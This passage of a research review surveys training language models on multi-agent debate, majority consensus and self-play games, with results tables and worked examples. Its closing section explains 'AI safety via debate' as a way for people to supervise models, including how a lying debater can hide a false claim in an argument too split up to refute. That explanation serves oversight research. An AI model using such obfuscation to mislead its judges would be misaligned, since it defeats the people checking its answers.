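|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2B | 7.7 → 23.5 | 32.4 → 42.6 | 23.0 → 43.9 | 49.6 → 58.5 |
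| Llama 3B | 27.9 → 40.7 | 37.8 → 51.9 | 57.3 → 65.0 | 65.6 → 71.7 |
| Phi 4B | 34.6 → 34.6 | 44.4 → 46.7 | 67.3 → 76.9 | 79.6 → 84.7 |
| Llama 8B | 22.9 → 46.0 | 32.8 → 59.7 | 57.9 → 77.4 | 74.0 → 81.9 |

The paper's headline gains are in percentage points, despite their percent signs. The 26.87-point gain for debate came from Llama 8B on MATH, a relative increase of 82%. The 21.51-point gain for single answers also came from Llama 8B, on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test. The 27.6-point gain in consistency, the share of repeated answers that match the most common one, came from Qwen 2B on GSM8K.

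A single answer from the trained model beat the untrained model's debate in only three of the eight comparisons in the table, so it usually didn't fully replace the debate.

The starting scores are also very low because each answer could use only 256 tokens, and many were cut off before reaching a conclusion. Samanta and colleagues repeated some tests with a limit of 2,048 tokens, which no answer reached.

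| Model and test (%, before → after) | Consistency, 256 tokens | Accuracy, 256 tokens | Consistency, 2,048 tokens | Accuracy, 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2B, MATH | 12.0 → 27.8 | 11.6 → 26.8 | 42.8 → 49.7 | 38.9 → 45.2 |
| Qwen 2B, GSM8K | 26.4 → 54.0 | 25.9 → 52.7 | 50.6 → 73.5 | 48.9 → 71.3 |
| Llama 3B, MathQA | 31.2 → 49.4 | 29.1 → 45.8 | 49.8 → 67.3 | 45.8 → 60.8 |

On MATH, giving the untrained Qwen a longer output limit raised its accuracy by 27 points, while training it under the short limit raised accuracy by 15. Under the longer limit, training added only 6 points on MATH, but 22 on GSM8K and 15 on MathQA. So the method does more than teach models to finish within the limit, though how much more depends heavily on the test.

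The claim that the training generalises to new subjects also calls for caution. After training on mathematics, Qwen's score on GPQA rose from 0.4% to 16.7%. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. The model probably learned more about answering in the required format than about science.

### Is debate a better teacher than a vote?

The researchers also trained models on a plain vote over the copies' first answers, to find out whether the debate was necessary. One version rewarded answers that matched the vote, and another used DPO pairs, as MACA does. The table gives the accuracy of a single answer.

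| Test and model (% correct) | Untrained | Vote, rewards | Vote, pairs | Debate, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH: Qwen 2B | 9.4 | 27.4 | 11.7 | 26.1 |
| MATH: Llama 3B | 40.2 | 45.5 | 43.6 | 52.7 |
| MATH: Phi 4B | 39.8 | 45.9 | 39.9 | 46.7 |
| MATH: Llama 8B | 36.0 | 43.5 | 39.7 | 53.1 |
| GSM8K: Qwen 2B | 26.4 | 50.9 | 42.3 | 50.2 |
| GSM8K: Llama 3B | 72.8 | 50.5 | 74.4 | 76.5 |
| GSM8K: Phi 4B | 76.4 | 81.2 | 82.3 | 83.7 |
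| GSM8K: Llama 8B | 67.8 | 54.3 | 80.7 | 86.0 |

Debate beat the vote with pairs in all eight rows and the vote with rewards in six. This is better evidence for debate than most of the comparisons at answering time, but the methods didn't use equal amounts of compute. The vote used three answers per question, while debate used six. Training took 0.73 to 1.68 GPU hours with debate, 0.075 to 0.58 with the vote with pairs, and 2.2 to 7.7 with the vote with rewards. A vote over six answers, or a longer run of training on votes, would have been a fairer comparison.

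The models also don't seem to need practice with one another's arguments to give better single answers. In MACA, the training prompts include the other copies' first answers. When the researchers left these out, the accuracy of first answers averaged 51.9% across eight combinations of model and test, compared with 51.5% when they were included. Including them helped slightly in later debates, raising the accuracy of the final vote from 61.5% to 62.5%.

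### Separate copies or one model

A model that trains repeatedly on its own consensus may end up giving nearly the same solution every time, which leaves little for later debates to correct. In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by training several copies of the model separately. Three copies specialise in writing first answers, and three more act as critics that revise them. Each first-answer copy trains only on its own solutions that match the debate's final majority answer. Each critic trains on its own debates that ended on the majority answer, including some that began with a different answer.

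The table shows results after one round of training on 500 questions. The test questions came from the three easiest levels of MATH.

| Model (% correct) | Vote, untrained | Debate, untrained | Trained on votes, then vote | One model trained on debates, then debate | Separate copies trained on debates, then debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 51.4 | 55.7 | 53.4 | 56.8 | 60.6 |
| Phi-3 4B | 47.2 | 53.4 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 58.8 |
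| Mistral 7B | 16.8 | 18.2 | 18.9 | 19.2 | 22.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 47.2 | 51.6 | 52.2 | 52.4 | 57.4 |

Comparing the last two columns is the best test of keeping copies separate, since both use debate for training and for answering. Separate copies scored 2 to 5 points higher. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so any single gap could be luck, but all four are in the same direction.

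The difference grew over five rounds of training. The separate copies of Phi-3 rose from 58.8% to 66.0% and those of Mistral from 22.5% to 28.2%, while a single model stopped improving after the first round and then got worse, as its solutions became more alike. But the user still has to run the whole debate to get an answer, and avoiding that is the main attraction of training on debates. Subramaniam and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs much more computing resources than ordinary training, both during training and in use.

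In *Debate, Train, Evolve*, Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) also aimed to end with one model. Their copies debate for up to five rounds. They prompt each copy to look for errors in its own answer, criticise two others, and give a new reasoning step if it changes its answer. This prompt reduced how often copies switched to another copy's wrong answer without new reasoning, from 28% to 13%. They then train a single model by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 2 points for matching the consensus, 0.5 for using the right format and up to 0.5 for brevity.

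After one round, the six models Srivastava and colleagues tested gained an average of 8.9 percentage points on GSM-Plus, a harder version of GSM8K. Single answers from the trained models also beat debates among three copies of the untrained models by 2.4 points. Most models improved on GSM8K too, but Qwen2.5 7B fell from 90.7% to 88.3%, which they attribute to shortcuts it had learned from the debates. A second round of training added little and often lowered accuracy, especially in small models. But MACA's later rounds typically added one to three points, so a single model doesn't always stop improving as quickly as it did in Subramaniam's experiment.

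Srivastava and colleagues' main results don't include a model trained on plain votes, but another of their experiments suggests such a model might have done well. Models trained on every question scored an average of 4.4 points higher than models trained only on the questions the copies had debated. All the copies had agreed immediately on the additional questions, so those labels came from a vote without debate. The full set was also larger, which may explain some of the difference.

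### When the majority is wrong

In one of MACA's published debates, three copies of the model were asked when a passenger should leave for an 8 pm flight. The passenger must arrive two hours early and needs an hour to drive and park, so the answer is 5 pm. One copy added the hour to the flight time and answered 9 pm. Another had noticed the 6 pm arrival time, but switched to 9 pm after reading the first copy's answer. The third answered 5 pm and explained the others' mistake. By MACA's rule, the two 9 pm solutions form the majority, so training on this debate would make the only correct solution less probable.

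To see what repeated training could do, suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.7 on 60% of questions and 0.3 on the other 40%. On each question in the second group, all its wrong answers are the same. Suppose also that a large vote always picks the model's most probable answer, and that each round of training moves the probability of that answer halfway to 1.

| Rounds of training | Average accuracy | Consistency | Accuracy on the harder questions | Chance that five answers to a harder question are all wrong |
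|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.0% | 70.0% | 30.0% | 16.8% |
| 1 | 57.0% | 85.0% | 15.0% | 44.4% |
| 2 | 58.5% | 92.5% | 7.5% | 67.7% |

Average accuracy rises towards 60%, which the model could already reach by voting before it was trained. Its consistency rises much faster than its accuracy, and it gets worse at two fifths of the questions. Asking it the same question five times also becomes a less useful check, because its answers stop disagreeing on the questions it tends to get wrong.

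*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) reports something like this in a model that reads charts. Researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B on the majority of its own eight answers about five kinds of chart. On kinds where the majority had already been wrong, notably scatter plots, the model became more consistent in giving the wrong answer, although the size of the effect varied. On two kinds that it hadn't trained on, it became more self-consistent but less accurate. The experiment was small, with 250 charts for training and 100 held out, and it used a plain vote. A debate could have the same problem, since its training label is also the majority answer.

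The danger is greatest on hard questions. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty. *RESTRAIN* (2025) found that the chance of a majority being right falls almost in line with its size. Some training methods make matters worse by giving small majorities more influence. In a common form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer with others to the same question, *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) shows that the weight on an answer matching the majority is

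√((1 − f) / f),

where f is the share of answers that match. If two answers out of eight match, each gets a weight of 1.73. If seven match, each gets 0.38. An answer backed by a weak and probably unreliable majority therefore has more than four times the influence of one backed by a strong majority. The paper's remedy is to reward the majority answer only when it is clearly ahead.

These problems make it surprising that MACA did about as well with majority labels as with known answers. For Llama 8B trained with DPO, single answers on MATH scored 46.4% with majority labels and 45.1% with known answers. Yet in a sample of 742 problems, majority solutions were right only 68.0% of the time, compared with 28.1% for minority solutions. Some training runs with known answers went badly for other reasons, which makes majority labels look better by comparison, but that can't explain the Llama 8B result.

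Dylan P. (2026) offers an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each training update combines many questions and changes parameters that the model uses for all of them. A question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. If the errors on different questions push the parameters in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel. Randomly reversing up to 30% of the correct labels left the direction of the update intact, but reversing the same share according to a common rule destroyed it. My worked example assumes that each question trains in isolation, so it is too pessimistic about scattered mistakes. It is more realistic for a misconception that affects many questions, such as misreading every scatter plot in the same way. Even with scattered errors, training on known answers eventually did better on new questions.

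*Dual Consensus* (2026) tries to detect when the most popular answer is wrong by training a second copy of the model to unlearn that answer. It then scores each answer by 2pq / (p + q), where p and q are the answer's probabilities in the two copies. If a wrong answer falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the right one from 0.3 to 0.25, their scores are 0.17 and 0.27, so the right answer wins. This works only if unlearning suppresses the wrong answer more than the right one, which the paper's proof assumes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that safeguards like these still derive their training signal from the model's own answers.

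Samanta and colleagues concede that their method may amplify a model's biases and doesn't check the reasoning directly. It also needs a model that can already solve some of the problems. Under the 256-token limit, Qwen 2B solved none of 40 competition problems before or after training on easier mathematics.

### Training with known answers

Liu and colleagues avoid the problem of false majorities by using an answer key, so training rewards the right answer even when most of the model's solutions are wrong. In their method, Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning, a model writes eight solutions to a problem. The software picks two, usually one for each of the two most common answers, and presents one as the model's own and the other as another debater's. The model compares the two and writes new solutions. Training rewards correct answers at both stages, so the model practises solving problems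 alone and choosing between rival solutions.

The table compares training on debates with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same mathematics problems. Scores are averages over four competition-style tests, and the debates used five copies of the model and one exchange.

| Model (% correct, ordinary → self-debate training) | One answer | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 30.8 → 32.3 | 33.6 → 35.8 |
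| Qwen3 4B | 51.1 → 52.4 | 52.9 → 57.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.7 → 56.3 | 53.6 → 61.6 |

The gains were larger for debates than for single answers. In debates among copies of the 4-billion-parameter model, changes from wrong to right rose from 5.3% to 9.4%, and changes from right to wrong fell from 3.3% to 2.2%. Some of the ability carried over to multiple-choice questions outside mathematics, where debate accuracy rose from 70.7% to 73.8%.

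The trained copies could still mislead one another. When five of them had to simplify (−k + 4) + (−2 + 3k), one made up an extra question about the coefficient of k and answered 2 instead of 2k + 2. More copies switched to the wrong answer as the debate went on. Wrong first answers to this problem averaged 7,121 tokens, compared with 2,227 for right ones, so Liu and colleagues suspect that the long mistaken solutions dominated what the copies read.

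Self-debate training also uses more computation per step, so Liu and colleagues compared 125 steps of it with 200 steps of ordinary training, and they report that the shorter run used fewer resources in total. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the self-debate run scored higher in debate (55.8% against 52.9%) but slightly lower in a vote over first answers (51.8% against 52.8%). The advantage in debate therefore didn't come just from extra training, but the improvement in first answers may have. Of the four studies, this one comes closest to matching training computation, but both runs used known answers. None of the four studies compares training on a debate's consensus with training on a plain vote using the same amount of computation.

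## Games a model plays against itself

A game can settle a disagreement within a model about a single question without changing the model. A model can also train by playing thousands of games against itself to improve its general reasoning. This training affects uncertainty only indirectly, by making later mistakes less likely.

### Answering and judging as two players

A model often contradicts itself when a user asks it for an answer and then asks it to judge one. It might favour "Chicago" as Barack Obama's birthplace, but rate "Honolulu" as more likely to be correct when it checks each city in turn. Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *The Consensus Game*, treated answering and judging as two players in a game, with one model supplying the starting beliefs of both:

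1. The software picks the label "correct" or "incorrect" at random and shows it only to the first player, the generator.
2. The generator chooses an answer from a fixed list to match the label.
3. The second player, the discriminator, sees the answer and guesses the label.
4. Both players score 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The players score most when they agree on which answers are correct, even if they are both wrong. If both treated "Nairobi" as correct and "Honolulu" as incorrect, they would get full marks. Each player therefore loses points for moving away from the model's original probabilities. The penalty is a constant λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

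The players don't exchange any arguments. The model only supplies probabilities, by scoring each answer after the prompts "Answer:" and "Incorrect Answer:" and by rating whether each answer is correct. The software then adjusts the two players' probabilities 5,000 times, which takes about a fifth of a second. After each adjustment, a player's probability for a choice is roughly proportional to

starting probability × e^(average payoff / λ).

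Suppose the only answers are Honolulu and Chicago. Given the label "correct", the generator starts with probabilities of 0.4 for Honolulu and 0.6 for Chicago, and it reverses them for "incorrect". The discriminator starts with a 0.8 probability that Honolulu is correct and a 0.2 probability that Chicago is. Each label comes up half the time, so the payoff for offering an answer as correct is half the discriminator's probability, or 0.4 for Honolulu and 0.1 for Chicago. With λ = 0.1, as in the experiments, the generator's new weights are 0.4 × e⁴ = 21.8 for Honolulu and 0.6 × e¹ = 1.6 for Chicago, which gives Honolulu a probability of 93%.

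The discriminator adjusts at the same time. Its weights for calling Honolulu correct and incorrect are 0.8 × e² = 5.9 and 0.2 × e³ = 4.0, so its probability for Honolulu drops from 80% to 60%. The real procedure takes smaller steps at first and averages over all earlier rounds. After 5,000 rounds, both players give Honolulu more than 98%. The software can then rank the answers by either player's final probabilities.

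In this example, the players settle on the answer of whichever one started out more confident. If the discriminator had started at 0.8 for Chicago and the generator at 0.6 for Honolulu, they would have agreed on Chicago just as strongly. The game can therefore settle on a wrong answer if the player that favors it starts out more confident, and the final 98% measures the players' agreement rather than the probability that their answer is correct.

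The table shows results for a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's first LLaMA model. The "rescaled" column comes from a step before the game starts that compares each answer's probability under the two prompts. An answer with a high probability under both prompts loses its advantage.

| Test (% correct) | Generator | Generator, rescaled | Discriminator | After the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 41.7 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 45.1 |
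| ARC-Easy (school science) | 71.2 | 73.0 | 65.0 | 76.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.9 | 59.3 | 48.5 | 61.4 |
| RACE-High (reading comprehension) | 47.9 | 58.9 | 55.1 | 62.8 |
| HHH (choosing helpful, honest and harmless replies) | 60.2 | 57.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |

The game beat the plain generator on all five tests, but much of the improvement came from rescaling. On ARC-Challenge, rescaling accounted for 7.4 of the 9.5 points gained. The game added most on RACE-High, where it scored 3.9 points more than rescaling alone, and it accounted for the whole 3.4-point gain on MMLU. On HHH, it did much worse than the discriminator alone, because the game pulled a good discriminator's answers toward those of a poor generator.

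Jacob and colleagues also report that the 7-billion-parameter version, using the game, beat the 65-billion-parameter version on ARC-Challenge, 58.3% to 56.0%. The larger model was tested without rescaling, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the game helps.

On GSM8K, each method chose among the same 20 sampled solutions. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 22.5% with a majority vote and 23.0% with the game, and the smaller model scored 14.7% and 15.1%. Both gaps are smaller than the usual variation between runs. So the game improved on a single ranking of multiple-choice options but hardly on a majority vote.

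### Why self-play needs a rule for winning

AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing itself, without human games. This worked because the rules of Go determine who wins, so nobody has to judge the moves. The opponent also improves as fast as the player, which keeps the matches challenging. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) point out in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* that in certain two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play is theoretically guaranteed to reach the best possible strategy if the model is large enough and has enough computation.

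Most questions people ask a language model have no such rule for deciding a winner. If two copies disagree about where a scientist was born, their conversation alone can't establish which one is right. Training on consensus uses the majority answer instead, and training with a judge uses the judge's verdict. *SPADE* (2026) describes other methods that compare the model's text with human demonstrations or let the model grade itself. *SPICE* (2025) draws its questions from documents, and compares this with methods that check answers by running code or have the model invent questions without source documents.

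These substitutes have limits. A model that grades itself can reinforce its own mistakes. Learning from demonstrations seems to have a ceiling, since *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) found that scores levelled off after the third of six rounds. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that models trained on their own questions often improve at first and then collapse, partly because the newly worded questions keep testing the same skills.

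Another approach is to have the model play a real game, in which software can check who won, and hope that the skills it learns carry over to other problems.

### A word-guessing game

*Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses a game called Adversarial Taboo. The attacker knows a secret word and tries to get the defender to say it without realising. The attacker can talk about anything related to the word but can't say it. If the word is "conversation", for instance, the attacker might ask what two friends do over coffee. The defender wins by announcing the correct word, and loses by announcing a wrong one or unknowingly saying the secret word. If nobody wins within the turn limit, the game is a draw. Software can decide the result by searching the text for the word.

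The models were too weak to follow the rules at first, so the researchers trained them to imitate games played by GPT-4. Each model then played itself in three rounds, using words from a list of 50,000, and trained on the winning side's moves. The researchers also mixed in some ordinary instruction data to preserve the models' general abilities.

Across eight tests of knowledge and reasoning, the average score of Llama 2 7B rose from 49.2 to 50.2 after imitation and to 52.6 after self-play. Baichuan 2 13B, a Chinese model, went from 54.2 to 55.5 and then 56.8. Much of the improvement didn't depend on self-play. With training on instruction data alone after imitation, the models reached 51.2 and 55.8, only 0.5 and 0.3 points below their scores after the first round of self-play. Later rounds widened the gap, but they also involved more training.

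The choice of game seems to matter. Llama 2 scored lower after self-play on Twenty Questions or a city-guessing game than it had before any training. Players don't compete in either game, and Cheng and colleagues attribute Taboo's better results to competition. But the city game also covers a much narrower range of topics.

### SPIRAL

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on three games. In tic-tac-toe, both players see the whole board. In Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards, each player holds one hidden card and decides whether to bet or fold. In Simple Negotiation, players trade resources without knowing how much the other player values each resource. One model plays both sides, writing out its reasoning before each move. The winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw. Training then makes the winner's text more probable and the loser's less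 so.

The raw reward can mislead because the two sides may not have equal chances. In tic-tac-toe, moving first is an advantage, so a first player may win without having reasoned well. The researchers corrected for this by keeping a running average b of the reward for each role in each game, and training on

advantage = reward − b.

Suppose the first player averages 0.4 and the second −0.4. A win then counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second, while a loss counts as −1.4 for the first and −0.6 for the second. The model therefore gets more credit for winning from the weaker position.

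Without this correction, the models stopped reasoning. Their traces shrank from about 2,000 characters to little more than a move such as "bet", and their score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With the correction, traces stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the score rose from 40% to 47%.

The next table shows average accuracy on eight tests, most of them in mathematics. The middle column is for models trained to imitate 25,000 records of games played by the larger Qwen3 32B.

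| Model (% correct) | Before training | Imitating expert games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| OctoThinker 8B, base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-trained | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The games improved mathematics scores even though they contain no school mathematics, but the large gains were in base models. The two models that had already been trained to answer questions gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Self-play may therefore have taught the base models to work through a problem and state an answer, which other training would also have taught them. Playing one game produced nearly the full gain, since Qwen3 4B scored 43.4% after playing only Kuhn poker.

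Liu, Yu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for reasoning habits that might carry over from games to mathematics. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of game records and 71% of mathematics solutions. Expected-value calculations, which are central to poker, appeared in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. These counts are consistent with transfer, but don't show that the habits caused the higher scores.

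### Is a copy a better opponent than a stranger?

The researchers also trained models against fixed opponents. Training collapsed when the opponent made random moves. Playing against Mistral Small 3 or Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite helped at first, but the gains levelled off below those from self-play.

| Training step | Win rate against Gemini, when training against it | Win rate against an earlier copy, in self-play |
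|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

One advantage of self-play is that the model's opponent, a copy of itself, is never far too strong or too weak. A model that loses every game gets the same reward whatever it does, so it has little to learn from.

The researchers also read the rise to 62.5% as a sign that the model had learned to exploit Gemini's weaknesses. That may be right, but the model would also win more often if it were just getting better at the games. The steady 51% in self-play is equally ambiguous, because two copies that had both stopped learning would also split their games about evenly. The better evidence is that self-play raised scores on the reasoning tests.

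### When strict competition fails

Liao and colleagues tested how much the goal of a game matters. In Deal or No Deal, two players divide some books, hats and balls, each with private values for the items. After talking, each secretly submits the items it wants. If the two lists don't add up to the whole collection, both players score zero. If they do, and the items are worth X to one player and Y to the other, the first player's reward is

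X + λY.

λ sets how much the other player's score counts in each player's objective. The researchers used 1 for full cooperation, 0 for ordinary bargaining and −1 for strict competition. In each of up to ten rounds, they had GPT-3.5 play 500 games against itself, then trained it on the dialogues with above-average scores. People also played games with the cooperative and bargaining versions of the model.

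| Average score, before → best after training | Against itself | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| Ordinary bargaining | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |

After self-play under strict competition, the model reached valid deals with itself more often, but it did no better against GPT-4 and failed to reach a deal with people in about 95% of preliminary games. Liao and colleagues found that it had learned to submit the items its opponent should get instead of its own. Suppose the model agrees to take three books and leave two hats and a ball for the other player. If both players list the other's share, the two lists still include every item exactly once, so self-play doesn't penalize the mistake. But if the other player is a person who lists their own share, both lists contain the hats and the ball, and the deal fails.

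This doesn't contradict the theory about zero-sum games, which assumes enough training to find the best strategy. The model started with so few successful games that a handful of odd ones could dominate its training. Strict competition also suited the game poorly. A lopsided deal gives the worse-off player a negative reward, while a failed deal gives both players zero, so the worse-off player does better by refusing.

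Even in the other versions, the model mostly learned to complete the game. In ordinary bargaining, the share of games against itself that ended in a valid deal rose from 6.8% to 96.4%, and the share of messages that GPT-4 classified as contradictory or impossible fell from 27% to 6%. In games against people, more training was no longer linked to higher scores once the researchers excluded games that ended without a deal. The model had become more coherent, which is useful, but not noticeably better at negotiating.

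### Do more varied games help?

*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expanded SPIRAL's three games to 29 kinds, with 336 variants. A language model wrote the new games inside templates that fixed how the reward worked. A second model then wrote its own version of each game from the same description, and the researchers rejected any game whose two versions ever produced different results.

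A small model first imitated Qwen3 32B playing the games against itself, then improved through its own self-play. For comparison, other copies of the small model imitated Qwen3 32B on SPIRAL's games or on ordinary reasoning problems, using the same number of tokens. The scores are averages over 13 tests.

| Model (% correct) | Before training | Imitation: ordinary problems | Imitation: SPIRAL's games | Imitation: 29 kinds of game | 29 kinds, then self-play |
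|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral Nemo | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4 9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

More varied games transferred better, by 1.9 to 5.2 points. In a separate test with Qwen3 4B, going from 4 kinds of game to 23 raised the score from 59.1% to 63.5% with the same number of game records. *Stratagem* (2026), which also trains models through game self-play, got its best results on six of nine tests by using several games.

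Many of the new betting and negotiation games require arithmetic, so some of the benefit may come from practising it rather than from the games' variety. For Qwen3 4B, the advantage over SPIRAL's games was concentrated in mathematics, and scores for logic and for keeping track of objects were slightly lower.

Most of the improvement also came from imitating a larger model. Self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points, and even that gain depended on a new baseline for correcting the reward. A model plays each of the 336 game variants only a few times, too few for SPIRAL's running averages to be reliable. Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore combined the average reward from other recent plays of the same game with a prediction based on the game's rules and size. If four other plays averaged 0.5 and the prediction was 0.1, the two would be weighted equally, giving a baseline of 0.3. With SPIRAL's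 baseline instead, self-play on the same games slightly lowered the scores of Mistral Nemo and GLM-4.

### Games, or any reinforcement learning?

Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) compared training on games with other training more directly in *GlyphBench*. They trained three copies of Qwen3.5 4B with the same reinforcement learning recipe, one on 100 game tasks, one on 100 mathematics problems and one on 100 coding problems. They then tested all three on 3,100 puzzles and problems from the Reasoning Gym collection.

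| Training | Reasoning Gym (% correct) |
|---|---|
| None | 56.0 |
| Code | 59.0 |
| Mathematics | 62.3 |
| Games | 63.5 |

Training on mathematics produced more than four fifths of the gain that training on games did. The 1.2-point difference is statistically significant for these questions, but it might not recur if the training were repeated. Reasoning Gym also includes games, which may favour the model that trained on them. The changes on tests of competition mathematics and software engineering were inconclusive. The experiment shows that games can be good training material, but because the games were single-player, it doesn't show that a model needs to play itself.

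To benefit from reinforcement learning, a model seems to need a reward that depends on good reasoning. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) trained models on logic problems, then repeated the training with rewards that ignored whether the answer was right. Random rewards lowered the average on other tests by 1.3 points, and rewards for correct formatting left it unchanged. SPIRAL's failure against random opponents is further evidence for this. A game is one way to supply a reward that depends on good reasoning without an answer key.

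What the model learns may still be fairly shallow. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) trained small models on tic-tac-toe and examined how their internal features changed. Reinforcement learning greatly improved their play, but mainly by making them better at using information already in the prompt. The experiment covered only this one simple game, which a model can play well by reading the board carefully, so harder games might teach more.

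## Two copies arguing opposite sides before a judge

Most questions have no rules for deciding who won an argument about them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed leaving that decision to a judge. Two copies of a model argue in front of a person, who picks the winner, and developers train the model by self-play to win. The aim is to supervise models on questions the judge couldn't answer alone. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a debater's best strategy is to be honest.

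### How the game works

Both debaters see the question and state an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then the judge chooses the debater who said the most true and useful things. The debaters may give the same answer, though most experiments assign them opposite ones. After training, the model can answer questions without debating.

One of Irving's examples is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge may prefer Bali until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob may reply that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that the debaters think will decide the matter, rather than a full comparison of the two places.

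A short debate can settle a very large question. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million, and the judge can only add, subtract and check whether a single number is prime. Bob asks her for the count in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob picks it. After about twenty halvings they reach a single number, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class of problems that need only a modest amount of memory but may need an enormous amount of time.

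The only machine-learning experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, received six pixels of each picture. With random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to name a false digit in advance, because it could then change which digit it argued for during the game.

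### What the proposal assumes

The debaters must be about equally capable, or the stronger one could tell lies that the other can't expose. Two copies of one model meet this requirement. The judge also needs some evidence that the debaters can't fake. In the digit game, the debaters chose which pixels to reveal but couldn't change them.

Debate also needs a capable judge. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and they may not follow a technical dispute even when each step is simple. Judges must also accept that one exposed flaw can lose the debate, however good the debater's other points were. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) dropped Irving's rule that judges must vote against a debater caught in a lie.

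Finally, training has to find something close to the best strategy. Irving and colleagues worry about a cycle in which both copies become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then one starts lying again and beats the other.

### Arguments too tangled to refute

The main objection, known as the obfuscated arguments problem, is that a liar can break a false claim into so many parts that nobody can find the false one. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano saw this happen around 2020 when they had people debate questions, many of them physics puzzles.

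Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method finds them in a reasonable time. Alice divides the range where the smaller factor must lie into ten parts and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these ten claims is false, but he has to guess which, so he has a one in ten chance of being right. If Alice divides the chosen part into ten again, and then once more, his chance falls to one in a thousand, so he usually loses even though both of them know the number isn't prime.

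*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates that an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check, which loses the main advantage of following a single line of dispute.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed Bob's job instead. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw and only estimates how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks a part and says whether his estimate is too low or too high. They repeat this with smaller and smaller parts until they reach one that a person can judge. Apart from a scaling factor, Alice's reward in each round is

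direction × (result − Bob's estimate),

where the direction is +1 for "too low" and −1 for "too high", and the result is 1 for true and 0 for false. Before the final round, the result comes from Bob's own estimates for the smaller parts, so he loses points if his estimates are inconsistent. Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses.

In the prime number example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten parts is false and give each a 0.9 chance of being true. If Alice picks a part at random and says "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average reward is zero. Her average reward can be positive only if she knows more than Bob about where the flaw is. If the number were prime, all ten parts would be true, and she would gain 0.1 every time.

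That reward is small and shrinks with each further division, because Bob can reject a claim that needs all ten parts by doubting each part slightly. The method therefore works best for arguments that survive small errors, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stable. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, for example, and a sixth of all the studies turn out to be flawed, most of the rest still support it. Mathematical proofs are often not stable, since a single bad step can ruin them, and the researchers suggest checking those by computer.

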